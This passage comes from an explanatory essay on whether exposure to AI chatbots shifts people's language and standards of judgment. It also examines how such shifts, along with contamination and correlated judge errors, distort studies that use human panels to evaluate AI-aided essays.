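Here $y_{j,t}$ is the share of episodes in month $t$ that contain comparison word $j$. The researchers chose the weights $w_j$ so that the weighted average matched the AI-favoured word's usage before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If a word was already rising, the average rises too, and only a departure from that path counts as an effect. They excluded close synonyms because ChatGPT could affect them too. If people start to say "delve" in place of "explore", comparing the two words exaggerates the change.

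Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in 44% more episodes of science and technology podcasts than the comparison words predicted, with a confidence interval from 22% to 63%. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common and 8 less common, and the effect was weaker for words it favours less. The researchers also repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in each of 28 earlier months, and found almost no acceleration. The objection that the words were already becoming more common therefore looks much weaker than it did in 2025.

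Yakura and colleagues also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that the researchers had secretly told to use one of two synonyms, for example "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about its vocabulary. The researchers point out that people pick up words from human partners to a similar degree, but many more people talk to the same chatbot than to the same person.

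The experiment shows that direct contact can change someone's words for a few minutes, and the podcasts show a change across a population lasting many months. Neither shows that AI's words reach people who never use it. A podcast host who says "meticulous" may have learned it from her own chats with AI, from AI-written articles or from a guest, and we can't tell which from the recordings. Yakura and colleagues simulated a network in which one heavily connected source spreads a word to people who have no contact with that source, but a simulation can only show that such spread is possible.

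### Strategies passed from person to person

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that tracked an AI's influence as it passed among people who had no contact with the AI. The researchers paid 1,155 people to find routes through networks of points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. People rarely find it because they avoid the losses. A simple AI found it within five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks.

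The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were AIs. All players in later generations were human. Each saw the scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and copied that player's moves before trying alone.

In 9 of the 15 populations that began with AIs, people in every later generation used the AI's strategy. The last generation came three generations after the last people who could have watched an AI play. The strategy died out in the other six. Only one person in the 15 all-human populations discovered it.

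An AI's influence can therefore persist without the AI, and may have reached even a reviewer who has never used one. But in this experiment everybody could see the strategy's advantage. About 87% of players chose to learn from the highest scorer available, and Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a strategy persists only if people can learn it and can recognise that it works better. Go and chess players have adopted ideas from AI systems under similar conditions, since they can see who wins. Essays on assisted dying have no such score, so an organiser can't tell from the experiment whether a habit like writing balanced lists would spread because it looks educated, or not spread at all.

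### Why changed expression is not a changed standard

Someone can say "meticulous" more often without thinking better of essays that contain it. She can also change her mind about assisted dying and still recognise a good argument on the other side. To see what a change in standards would be, suppose a judge's score for an essay is

$$\text{score} = b_0 + b_1 \times (\text{answers the main objection}) + b_2 \times (\text{gives both sides equal space})$$

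where each bracket is 1 if the essay has the feature and 0 if it lacks it. The judge's standards are the weights, $b_1$ and $b_2$. If a month with an AI aid raises $b_2$ from 0.2 to 0.8 and leaves $b_1$ at 1.0, she has learned to reward balance for its own sake. The aid could equally raise $b_1$, which most people would call an improvement.

Researchers could in principle measure this directly by randomly assigning some people to use an AI aid for a month, having everyone score the same essays before and after, and comparing how the weights they gave to different qualities changed. Few published studies, if any, have done this for arguments or advice. Such a study would detect only the effect of direct use. If the surrounding culture had shifted everyone's standards, the weights would change in both groups, and comparing the groups would not reveal the shift.

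In some experiments where people sorted images into clear categories, a biased AI also affected the judgments they made without its advice. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people classified images in a simulated medical diagnosis with advice from a fictitious AI that made systematic errors. They kept making the same kind of error when they later worked without it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), people decided whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Over repeated rounds, the answers they gave before seeing the AI's also became more biased.

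These results are the best experimental sign that AI can change how people judge as well as what they say. But they concern quick visual decisions, and people may hold more firmly to their idea of a good moral argument, which they have built up over years.

A change in skill can also look like a change in standards. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they judged whether items were true or false. AI helped while it was available, but their unaided accuracy afterwards declined during the study. The paper suggests short-term dependence or tiredness as partial explanations. The participants presumably still wanted to believe true things and reject false ones, but had become worse at telling them apart.

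Asking judges for their reasons helps, but doesn't show where those reasons came from. *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025) collected readers' explanations of their scores for two texts. Readers who preferred the first text praised its logic and its use of relevant studies, although an AI had made up the references. Valuing evidence is a sound standard that long predates chatbots, but these readers applied it without checking the references.

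The nearest field evidence on standards comes from hiring. In April 2023 the job site Freelancer.com gave some of its workers a tool that wrote a cover letter for a chosen job in one click. Employers could not see who had used it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied about five million letters and measured how closely each one matched the wording of the job post. Before the tool, employers were more likely to contact workers whose letters matched well. Afterwards that correlation fell by 52%. The drop extended to letters written without the tool and was larger among experienced employers. Employers also relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose link with being contacted rose by 22%.

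In terms of the formula, employers seem to have given tailored letters less weight. But the correlation also depends on how much letters differ, and letters probably became more alike because the tool helped the weaker writers most. If the spread of tailoring halved, the correlation could fall by about half even if employers' standards stayed the same. The correlation fell more among experienced employers, who were better placed to notice the change, which suggests that some did learn to discount tailored letters.

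Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used a different measure on the same site and also found that employers favoured customised applications before language models arrived but not afterwards. A tailored letter no longer showed effort, which had signalled ability. In their simulation of a market where applications reveal nothing about ability, the most able fifth of workers are hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

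AI may therefore change people's standards by changing what they see, even if it never advises them. Standards on Freelancer.com also shifted against AI-like writing, and that may have been sensible. A reviewer who is no longer impressed by polish once anyone can get it for free may be judging better than before.

### Reaction against AI style

Other people avoid AI's style because they dislike being associated with it. The podcast study by Yakura and colleagues caught such a reversal. The table shows how far the use of "delve" was above or below its estimated level without ChatGPT:

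| Podcasts | 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| General sample | +9% | −35% |

Use of "delve" began to fall around mid-2024, when the press and social media were discussing the word as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI's newer models also used it less, so people came across it less often. That could explain a return to the old level, but use fell below that level, which suggests that people were avoiding the word. In the general sample, use had hardly risen before it dropped by about a third, so even people who had never picked up the habit may have started avoiding the word. Some of the drop could instead be an error in the comparison, which is based on word use before ChatGPT's release and probably becomes less reliable each year.

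The use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which are less well known as signs of AI writing, did not reverse in the same way and stayed above expected levels. People seem to reject only the features they recognise, so a reviewer who dislikes AI prose may still have absorbed parts of it.

Readers react to a text's style and to AI's involvement in it, as well as to single words. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), one person thought a text was well written until she learned that AI had contributed to it, then felt it "lacked a soul" and lowered her rating. Others complained of a "mechanical" style. A blinded review doesn't tell reviewers whether AI was used, but those who recognise the style will infer it.

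Not everyone reacts this way. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025) found that people who used AI writing tools every day were more comfortable reading AI text than less frequent users, and that regular users trusted it more. But experience accounted for less than 1% of the variation in trust, and people who already trusted AI may have used it more. Two reviewers with equally heavy exposure to AI could still lean in opposite directions, so an organiser can't correct a score based only on how much each reviewer uses AI.

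A reviewer who dislikes the style of an aided essay may still be persuaded by its argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. A reviewer could give an aided essay a low mark for its writing and yet become more sympathetic to its view of patient choice.

These reactions can also change quickly enough to affect a year-long study. Suppose the panel scores the participants' first essays in January and their follow-up essays in December, and in between the reviewers grow tired of evenly balanced lists. The aided group's marks could fall by half a point even if its reasoning had not changed. The organiser can avoid this by having the panel score both sets in December, mixed together in random order.

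## What shared standards do to the results

Nobody knows how much AI has changed people's standards for a good argument, but an organiser can calculate how a given change would affect her study. Recruiting more people fixes only some of the problems that such a change causes.

### When cross-judging gives no warning

A simple model of a judge's average preference for aided essays over unaided ones is

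$$\text{preference} = D + wF$$

Here $D$ is the true difference in merit, in points. $F$ measures how much more strongly the aided essays show features typical of the aid, such as equal space for each side. The weight $w$ is the credit a judge gives those features beyond what they deserve. It is zero for a judge who rewards only merit, and negative for one who marks essays down for sounding like AI.

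For aided judges ($a$) and unaided judges ($u$), the interaction is then

$$I = (D + w_aF) - (D + w_uF) = (w_a - w_u)F$$

The true difference in merit cancels out, so the interaction depends only on $F$ and the difference between the two groups' weights. Suppose the aid makes essays slightly worse ($D = -0.2$), gives them more of its typical features ($F = 1$), and leaves its users with a weight of 0.8. The table shows how the results change as the unaided judges pick up the same taste elsewhere.

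| Unaided judges' weight | Aided judges' preference | Unaided judges' preference | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.6 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | +0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | +0.6 | +0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0 |

In the top row, the two groups disagree about which essays are better, so the organiser knows that something is wrong. In the bottom row, both groups prefer the worse essays by the same amount, and the results look like strong support for the aid. The disagreement becomes hard to detect well before that point. The best of the designs compared earlier, with 200 judges reading ten essays each, could reliably detect an interaction of 0.6, but it no longer reliably detects the disagreement once the unaided judges have a quarter of the aided judges' excess weight.

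A shared dislike of AI style causes the opposite mistake, in which a useful aid looks harmful. If the aid improves essays by 0.2 points and every judge has a weight of −0.5, both groups prefer the unaided essays by 0.3 points, and the interaction is again zero.

The organiser cannot estimate $w$ just by checking how much marks rise when an essay gives both sides equal space. That rise includes all the credit judges give for balance, and some of it may be deserved, since a writer who gives the other side room may have understood it better. A preference of +0.6 could result equally well from a harmful aid and judges with a weight of 0.8, or from an aid that improves essays by 0.6 and judges with no bias.

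She has more control over $F$. If she reduces each essay to a list of its arguments and this cuts $F$ from 1 to 0.1, judges with a weight of 0.8 will prefer the unaided essays by 0.12 points, so the result will at least have the right sign. In this example, the sign is right only if $F$ is below 0.25. $F$ may not fall that far, because a list of arguments can still contain traces of the aid.

An experiment on data labelling shows how much a shift in the judges' standard can inflate an AI system's score. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 paid workers labelled items on subjective tasks, some with an AI model's suggestions on the screen. The suggestions moved their labels towards the model's. When the researchers graded the model against these labels, its score for some categories was up to 0.56 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than against labels from people who saw no suggestions.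 The judgments of reviewers who have only used AI in the past would probably shift less than those of people who see its answer while they judge.

### A comparison group that already has the aid

Exposure also changes the unaided essays. Suppose the aid raises an essay's mark by $\delta$, and a share $c$ of the unaided writers have in effect received it through their own chatbots. The unaided group's average then rises by $c\delta$, and the difference between the groups shrinks to $(1-c)\delta$. The number of people a study needs grows with the inverse square of the difference it has to detect, so it grows by a factor of

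$$\frac{1}{(1-c)^2}$$

Medical researchers call this contamination. Hemming, Taljaard and colleagues (2021), in *Contamination*, account for people who receive only part of a treatment by multiplying the share of people exposed by the fraction of the full effect they get. If 60% of the unaided writers discuss moral questions with a chatbot and get half the aid's benefit from doing so, $c$ is 0.3.

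The table assumes an aid that raises marks by 0.3 standard deviations and a study with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. The figures for 0, 0.1 and 0.5 come from Hemming and colleagues, and the others follow from the same formula.

| Share $c$ | Difference left (standard deviations) | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 174 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 215 |
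| 0.3 | 0.21 | 356 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 697 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | about 17,400 |
| 1 | 0 | no number is enough |

The running example has 100 people in each group, which is enough to detect a difference of about 0.40 standard deviations. If $c$ is 0.3, the aid's true effect would have to be about 0.57 standard deviations for the study to have the same chance of detecting it.

Torgerson (2001), in *Contamination in trials*, argues that researchers can often deal with contamination by recruiting more people. In one medical example, a trial that needs 116 participants would need 236 if 30% of the comparison group received the treatment. Recruiting more people is reasonable at the levels of contamination common in medicine. In mental health trials, *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* found that typically about one in eight people in the comparison group had received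 the treatment, which raises the number needed by about 31%. Contamination could easily be much higher in a trial of an AI aid, because many people in the unaided group will already use something similar.

When $c$ reaches 1, both groups have had the same help, so there is no difference to detect, however large the sample. Even at 0.99, the study would need about 1.7 million people in each group. An organiser who finds no difference may conclude that the aid is useless, when the result shows only that it adds little to the tools people already use.

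Hemming and colleagues suggest treating a diluted result as a lower bound on the true effect. This works if contamination's only effect is to give the comparison group some of the treatment, and if nothing else biases the result. Neither condition can be assumed here. Unaided writers who deliberately avoid AI's style widen the gap, and biased judges make the result a lower bound on the effect they perceive rather than the true one. With $c$ at 0.3 and every judge's weight at 0.8, dilution would shrink the apparent benefit of the harmful aid in the earlier example from 0.6 to $0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$ points, but the aid would still appear to improve essays.

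If the organiser knows $c$, she can undo the shrinkage by dividing the measured difference by $1-c$. For example, dividing 0.21 by 0.7 gives the true difference of 0.30. Keogh-Brown, Bachmann and colleagues (2007), in *Contamination in trials of educational interventions*, used simulations and published data and found adjustments of this general kind less biased than ignoring contamination or leaving out people who did not follow their assigned treatment. But the margin of error must also be divided by 0.7, so the adjustment doesn't recover the lost precision. Keogh-Brown and colleagues also found few studies that had measured contamination. For an AI aid, the organiser can ask people how often they use a chatbot, but she has no easy way to learn what fraction of the aid's effect the chatbot gives them.

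Dilution can reduce the interaction in two ways. If a share $c$ of the unaided judges have the aided judges' weight, the gap between the groups' weights shrinks to $1-c$ of its original size. If the same share of unaided essays have the aid's typical features, $F$ shrinks by the same factor. With both effects and $c$ at 0.3, an interaction of 0.8 falls to 0.39, and the organiser needs about four times as many participants to detect it. With $c$ at 0.5, it falls to 0.2, and she needs 16 times the original number.

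### When it helps to randomise whole groups

Some contamination comes from the study itself. If the organiser recruits from local discussion clubs, aided members may pass on objections they learned from the aid, and unaided members may use them in their essays. She can prevent this by giving the aid to all members of a club or none.

The cost is a larger sample, because members of the same club tend to resemble one another. If each club has $m$ members and their results have a correlation of $\rho$, the study needs $1+(m-1)\rho$ times as many people. Comparing this with the cost of contamination, Hemming and colleagues show that randomising whole groups needs fewer people only when

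$$c > 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}}$$

With a correlation of 0.05, the threshold is about 17% for clubs of 10 and 46% for clubs of 50. Torgerson's rule of thumb is that groups are more efficient only above 30%. That figure lies between the two thresholds but doesn't show how much group size matters.

Randomising groups can also introduce bias if people join after learning which group they are in. Torgerson describes a trial of counselling to prevent heart disease that recruited nearly twice as many people for the comparison group, apparently because it was more attractive to join. Those who joined the counselling group were less likely to smoke, so they were at lower risk from the start. Hemming and colleagues consider this bias worse than contamination because it can push the result in either direction. Recruiting everyone before randomising avoids much of this problem, and much of the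 similar problem that arises when heavy AI users refuse to work without AI.

The method keeps out influence that passes between participants, but not the influence of commercial chatbots, which members of every club can use. If chatbots are the main source of contamination, the organiser would need a larger sample for little benefit. She would still have to randomise groups if people could only use the aid together, as with a tool that runs a whole club's debate.

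### How many judges a panel is worth

Adding judges helps because their individual mistakes tend to cancel out, but mistakes that they share do not. Suppose each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have an average correlation of $r$. The error in the average of $n$ judges then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right]$$

With fully independent judges, it would be $\sigma^2$ divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges, meaning how many independent judges would provide as much information as the actual panel:

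$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

| Judges on the panel | Worth at $r = 0.1$ | Worth at $r = 0.4$ | Worth at $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| No limit | 10 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.4, 20 judges are worth about 2.3 independent ones, and no panel can be worth more than $1/r$, or 2.5. Going from six judges to 100 adds the equivalent of less than half an independent judge.

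A larger panel can still look more reliable. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, uses a model much like the one above, in which a judge's verdict combines true quality, a lasting bias on visible features and some random variation. If 12 judges' biases have a correlation of 0.9, the panel removes bias only about as well as 1.1 judges would, but the random variation in its average falls to 0.29 of a single judge's. An organiser may trust the panel's verdict more because it barely changes from one reading to the next, although it is nearly as biased as one judge's.

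The best measurements of $r$ come from AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI models from seven families judge whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the most common answer among 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and adding similar models could not raise that number above 2.56.

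The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent models with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94%. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% expected if the models were independent.

The "correct" answer was the most common human answer, which is not always right. On 22 of the 51 pairs that all nine models got wrong, fewer than half of the people had chosen it, so some of these shared errors may have been defensible. But Kohli found a similar value, 1.99, when the models chose the better of two responses in a test with fixed answers.

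Choosing models from different companies didn't solve the problem. The errors of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, higher than the 0.44 between two OpenAI models. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling for online shops, did find lower correlations across model families (0.34) than within them (0.53). Its 21 AI judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The panel still did better than any of its members, so a panel can still be useful when it is equivalent to only a few independent judges.

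None of these figures should be used for human judges. Kohli estimates that a panel of people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, but based this on ten answers per item drawn from the pooled answers of the 100 people, not on individual people's errors. Those answers also date from 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT, so they can't show how alike people's errors are now.

Forecasting gives another rough comparison, in which the correct answers are known because the events have happened. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a correlation of 0.77 between three AI models' errors on 568 questions, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent judges. Spiro cites earlier research that found a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors. Twenty people would be equivalent to about 7 independent judges at a correlation of 0.1, and about 3 at 0.3.

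Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasts had moved towards the models' errors after ChatGPT's release, and found none. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Even before ChatGPT, people's errors across five topics followed a pattern much like the models', perhaps because models learn from human writing. Five topics are very few, but the result suggests that reviewers could share an AI aid's errors without having got them from the aid.

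### Why agreement doesn't show that judges are right

The organiser can't estimate $r$ from her panel's scores alone. The scores tell her how much the judges agree, but judges may agree because they all see an essay's merit or because they share a taste. Suppose any two judges' scores have a correlation of 0.4, about the level of agreement among the trained readers in the study of literary imitations. Three explanations fit this figure equally well:

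| Source of the agreement | Correlation of errors | Worth of 20 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely merit | 0 | 20 |
| Half merit, half shared taste | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| Entirely shared taste | 0.4 | 2.3 |

The reliability formula given earlier for blinded review would treat all three panels alike.

To tell the three panels apart, she needs answers she knows independently of the judges. She could plant 20 flaws in a set of practice essays, such as a misquoted statute or a conclusion that doesn't follow, and record which judges miss which flaws. If they tend to miss the same ones, their errors are correlated. Some of this correlation will arise because certain flaws are hard to spot, though difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between Kohli's AI panel and an independent one. The $r$ she measures this way also may not apply to judgments about moral values, where she has no known answers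 to check the judges against.

Medical statisticians face the same problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests for a disease that no test detects perfectly. They can fit a statistical model that infers each test's accuracy from how often the tests agree, but the result depends on what the model assumes about shared errors. In simulations, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that accuracy estimates are biased when the model assumes independent errors but the tests share some. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of such methods for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that with ten or fewer tests, it is usually very hard to tell from the data which form of dependence is right, even though the different models gave substantially different estimates. An organiser with six reviewers would find it at least as hard to tell from the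 reviews how the reviewers' errors are related.

A shift that affects every judge equally is even harder to see. Suppose five judges with no bias compare the aided and unaided essays, and then suppose all five had an excess weight of 0.8:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Judge 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Shared bias | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.6 |

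The judges differ from each other by the same amounts in both rows, so every measure of their disagreement is the same, including the margin of error of about 0.26. The second panel would report a clear benefit, from 0.34 to 0.86, for an aid that does harm. Even $r$ may not reveal this, because a correlation measures how errors vary around their average, not the average itself. An organiser who has known answers should therefore calculate the judges' average error as well as the correlation. More judges would narrow the margin around +0.6 without bringing the average closer to −0.2.

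Unanimity is no safeguard either. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a unanimously wrong panel looks exactly like a unanimously right one. If six independent judges are each right 70% of the time about whether an argument holds, their unanimous verdicts are right 99.4% of the time. But if all six repeat the view of one shared source on a quarter of the arguments, and that source is also right 70% of the time, their unanimous verdicts are right only 78% of the time, even though each judge is as accurate as before.

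In principle, too little disagreement could be a sign that reviewers aren't judging independently. Sasahara and colleagues describe how to compare a panel's disagreement with the amount expected from independent judges. But the comparison depends on estimates of the judges' accuracy and the questions' difficulty, which again require known answers.

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that in some cases no number of further judgments of the same kind will help. Suppose each judge approves a sound argument 80% of the time and an unsound one 20% of the time, but a shared bias makes her approve an unsound argument in the aid's style 80% of the time too. Eight of ten judges approve such an argument. An organiser who starts with even odds and assumes the judges are independent will multiply the odds by four for each approval and divide them by four for each rejection. She will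 put the odds that the unsound argument is sound at about 4,000 to 1.

If she instead starts out considering a sound argument without the bias and an unsound one with it equally likely, no number of reviews will change that, because both predict the same results. Yang and colleagues show that a different kind of evidence can distinguish the two if the bias affects it differently. For example, if the argument depends on a claim that the law requires a waiting period, she would learn more from reading the statute than from a thousand more approvals.

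## Whether shared exposure discredits the reviewers

An organiser can read a statute to settle a point of law, but no statute will tell her whether an essay gives a patient's wishes the right weight. Suppose six reviewers, all regular chatbot users, read the essays on assisted dying without knowing their origin and prefer the aided ones. A sceptic advises her to ignore the result, on these grounds:

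1. The reviewers hold their standards because of the aid, or because of systems like it.
2. They would hold those standards whether or not the standards were good.
3. Nothing independent of these systems supports the standards.
4. So the reviewers' approval adds nothing to the case for the aid.

This conclusion leaves open whether the reviewers are right. An organiser who accepts it should believe what she believed before the review. She should not treat the approval as evidence against the aid, because that would require a reason to think exposed reviewers approve bad aids more often than good ones.

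### Causes and reasons

The first premise is probably partly true of many reviewers. But "because" can introduce a reason as well as a cause. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of someone who believes that Tom's baby is a boy because they remember that the baby is named Owen. The memory helps cause the belief and is also a good reason for it.

A nurse on the panel might mark down essays that ignore pressure from relatives because a chatbot once raised the point. If she can explain why it matters, for instance that a careless law could lead to deaths the patients did not want, others can assess her explanation regardless of where she got the idea. If she can say only that good essays have a section for each side, she may have picked up a habit from the chatbot without understanding the reason for it.

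Schools, books and colleagues also form people's standards, and nobody thinks this makes all those standards worthless. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard more or less on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between truths that depend only on meaning, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and truths about the world. Those from Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. It disturbed Cohen that he might hold his view because of where he had studied.

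If every such influence discredited a belief, hardly any belief about politics or morality would survive. Vavova argues that people should lose confidence to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. An independent reason can't rely on the belief itself or on the arguments for it. Cohen had such a reason. He thought the two universities were equally good at training philosophers, yet their graduates held opposite views, so one group was wrong and it could easily have been his. If he had known that Harvard's professors were much more charismatic, and so more likely to attract uncritical followers, he could have kept his view.

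The comparison with schools therefore gives exposed reviewers only a partial defence. Suppose one popular chatbot encourages balanced essays, another encourages a single firm argument, and each system's regular users prefer the kind they are used to. Unless the organiser has reason to think one system is the better teacher, she should give less weight to both groups' views on whether an essay should be balanced. Their disagreement gives her no reason to doubt the views they share, for example that a writer should answer the main objection.

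But agreement doesn't prove that nothing is wrong. According to Vavova, White argues that worries like Cohen's are worries about disagreement. White accepts that Cohen should worry even if Harvard had no graduate students, as long as it would have produced dissenters if it had any. Vavova replies that people can have reason to distrust a belief even when nobody disagrees, as they would if a dictator had brainwashed the whole population. If nearly all reviewers use similar systems, they may never encounter rival standards, and the organiser will not get the kind of warning that Cohen got.

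### Followers who add no evidence

The sceptic's argument depends mostly on its second premise, and philosophers have studied a version of that premise for expert testimony. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from the followers, however many there are. This holds even if the guru is usually right and his followers are therefore just as accurate.

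Goldman proves the point by comparing how likely the opinions are if a claim is true and if it is false. Let $H$ be the claim that the aid improves reasoning, $X$ the approval of the aid's users, and $Y$ the approval of an outside reviewer. Then

$$\frac{P(X, Y \mid H)}{P(X, Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

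Suppose the organiser starts with even odds that the aid works, and the users are 1.5 times as likely to approve of it if it does. Their approval raises her confidence to 60%. If the reviewer would then agree with them 80% of the time whether or not the aid works, the last fraction is 1 and the organiser's confidence stays at 60%. If the reviewer would agree 80% of the time when the aid works but only 40% when it doesn't, the fraction is 2 and the organiser's confidence rises to 75%.

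Goldman calls the first kind of reviewer a "non-discriminating reflector". Such a reviewer need not copy the users or even know what they think, because two people can both reflect a third party. The sceptic suspects that a blinded panel and the users both reflect the AI systems that everyone uses.

According to Goldman, a second opinion can add evidence in two ways. The second person may reach the same conclusion by a separate route, as when two scientists run independent experiments. Or she may start from the first person's reasons, think of objections he missed, and find that those objections fail. A lawyer who learned from a chatbot to look for safeguards, but then tests each proposed safeguard against cases from her own practice, adds evidence in the second way.

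Jennifer Lackey's 2013 reply gives this kind of critical reliance more importance. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains it with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. Lackey holds that Chad's agreement adds some support if he first checked the answer, or at least considered whether Beth was reliable. If he copied blindly, his belief is irrational, and an observer can dismiss it for that reason without appealing to any principle about dependence. On this view, the organiser should ask whether each reviewer thought critically about the standards she picked up.

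Barnett answers with an example in which everyone is rational and nobody copies. Millions of people judge a chicken's sex by its strut, and one person, Dawn, judges it by its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the millions call a chicken male and Dawn calls it female, an onlooker should think male and female equally likely. The millions count as one opinion because anyone who knew their method could have predicted that they would agree.

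Thoughtful reviewers may be in the same position. Each may have decided, on reflection, that even-handedness is a sign of good reasoning. If all six then approve a balanced essay on that basis, the organiser learns little more than from one reviewer's approval. This is an extreme case of a low effective number of judges.

Critical reflection helps if it sometimes changes the answer. Barnett considers a case in which Chad finds and corrects half of Beth's mistakes. If Beth is right 90% of the time and Chad never spoils a correct answer, his agreement raises the chance that she is right to about 95%. But if he studies every answer for an hour and never changes one, his agreement adds nothing. The organiser should therefore look for cases where a reviewer disagreed with what her chatbot would have said and had a good reason for it. A reviewer's assurance that she always thinks for herself is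 much weaker evidence.

Disagreement alone isn't enough either. In another of Barnett's cases, Chad rolls a die and writes the opposite of Beth's answer whenever he gets a six. He is still right more often than not, and nobody can predict his answer with certainty, but the die roll adds no information about logic. Similarly, a tired reviewer whose scores vary randomly around a chatbot's isn't providing a second opinion.

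*When experts disagree* (2006) is more critical of Goldman. It accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that his principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that his formal argument makes an illegitimate assumption. A follower's choice of whom to follow can be informative. If a reviewer tried five AI systems and kept the one whose advice held up best, her choice is some evidence in that system's favour. Barnett would add that this evidence comes from her assessment of the system, and that her agreeing with it afterwards adds none.

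The sceptic's conclusion also does not follow from the second premise. A reviewer might have absorbed her standards uncritically and still use them to tell good essays from bad ones. Most people learn to check a writer's sources because a teacher told them to, and they would have obeyed a bad rule just as readily, but the checking still catches errors. The conclusion follows only if the standards favour the aid's work regardless of its quality. If an aid teaches people to ask for sources but leads them to write essays without any, reviewers who apply that standard will mark the essays down.

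### Majorities with a shared cause

Condorcet's jury theorem seems to favour large panels. If each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and the jurors judge independently given the facts of the case, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) show in *Independent Opinions?* how easily independence fails, even among jurors who never speak to each other. If sunshine makes people lenient, one juror's vote to acquit is evidence of good weather, and therefore evidence that the others will vote to acquit too.

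They replace the condition with a weaker one, in which jurors judge independently once the facts and all their shared circumstances are fixed. They call a problem "easy" if each juror's chance $p$ of being right in those circumstances is greater than one half. In a "hard" problem, the circumstances mislead people and each juror's chance of being right is only $1-p$. As the jury grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches the share of problems that are easy.

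For the essay panel, an easy essay is one where AI-shaped habits lead reviewers to the right verdict. A hard one might be a fair-minded, well-organised essay whose conclusion doesn't follow. In the table, each reviewer is assumed to be right about 70% of the time on easy essays and 30% on hard ones.

| Reviewers | Majority right if 80% of essays are easy | Majority right if 40% are easy |
|---|---|---|
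| 1 | 62% | 46% |
| 5 | 70% | 43% |
| 25 | 79% | 40% |
| No limit | 80% | 40% |

In the middle column, the larger panel is better, but it never overcomes the errors its members share. In the last column, it is worse than a single reviewer.

Dietrich and Spiekermann give a reason to expect more easy problems than hard ones. People who notice that they are usually wrong can reverse their opinions and become usually right. This is plausible for a doctor who later learns whether the diagnosis was correct. Reviewers of moral essays rarely learn whether their judgments were correct, so they could be wrong about most hard cases for years without noticing.

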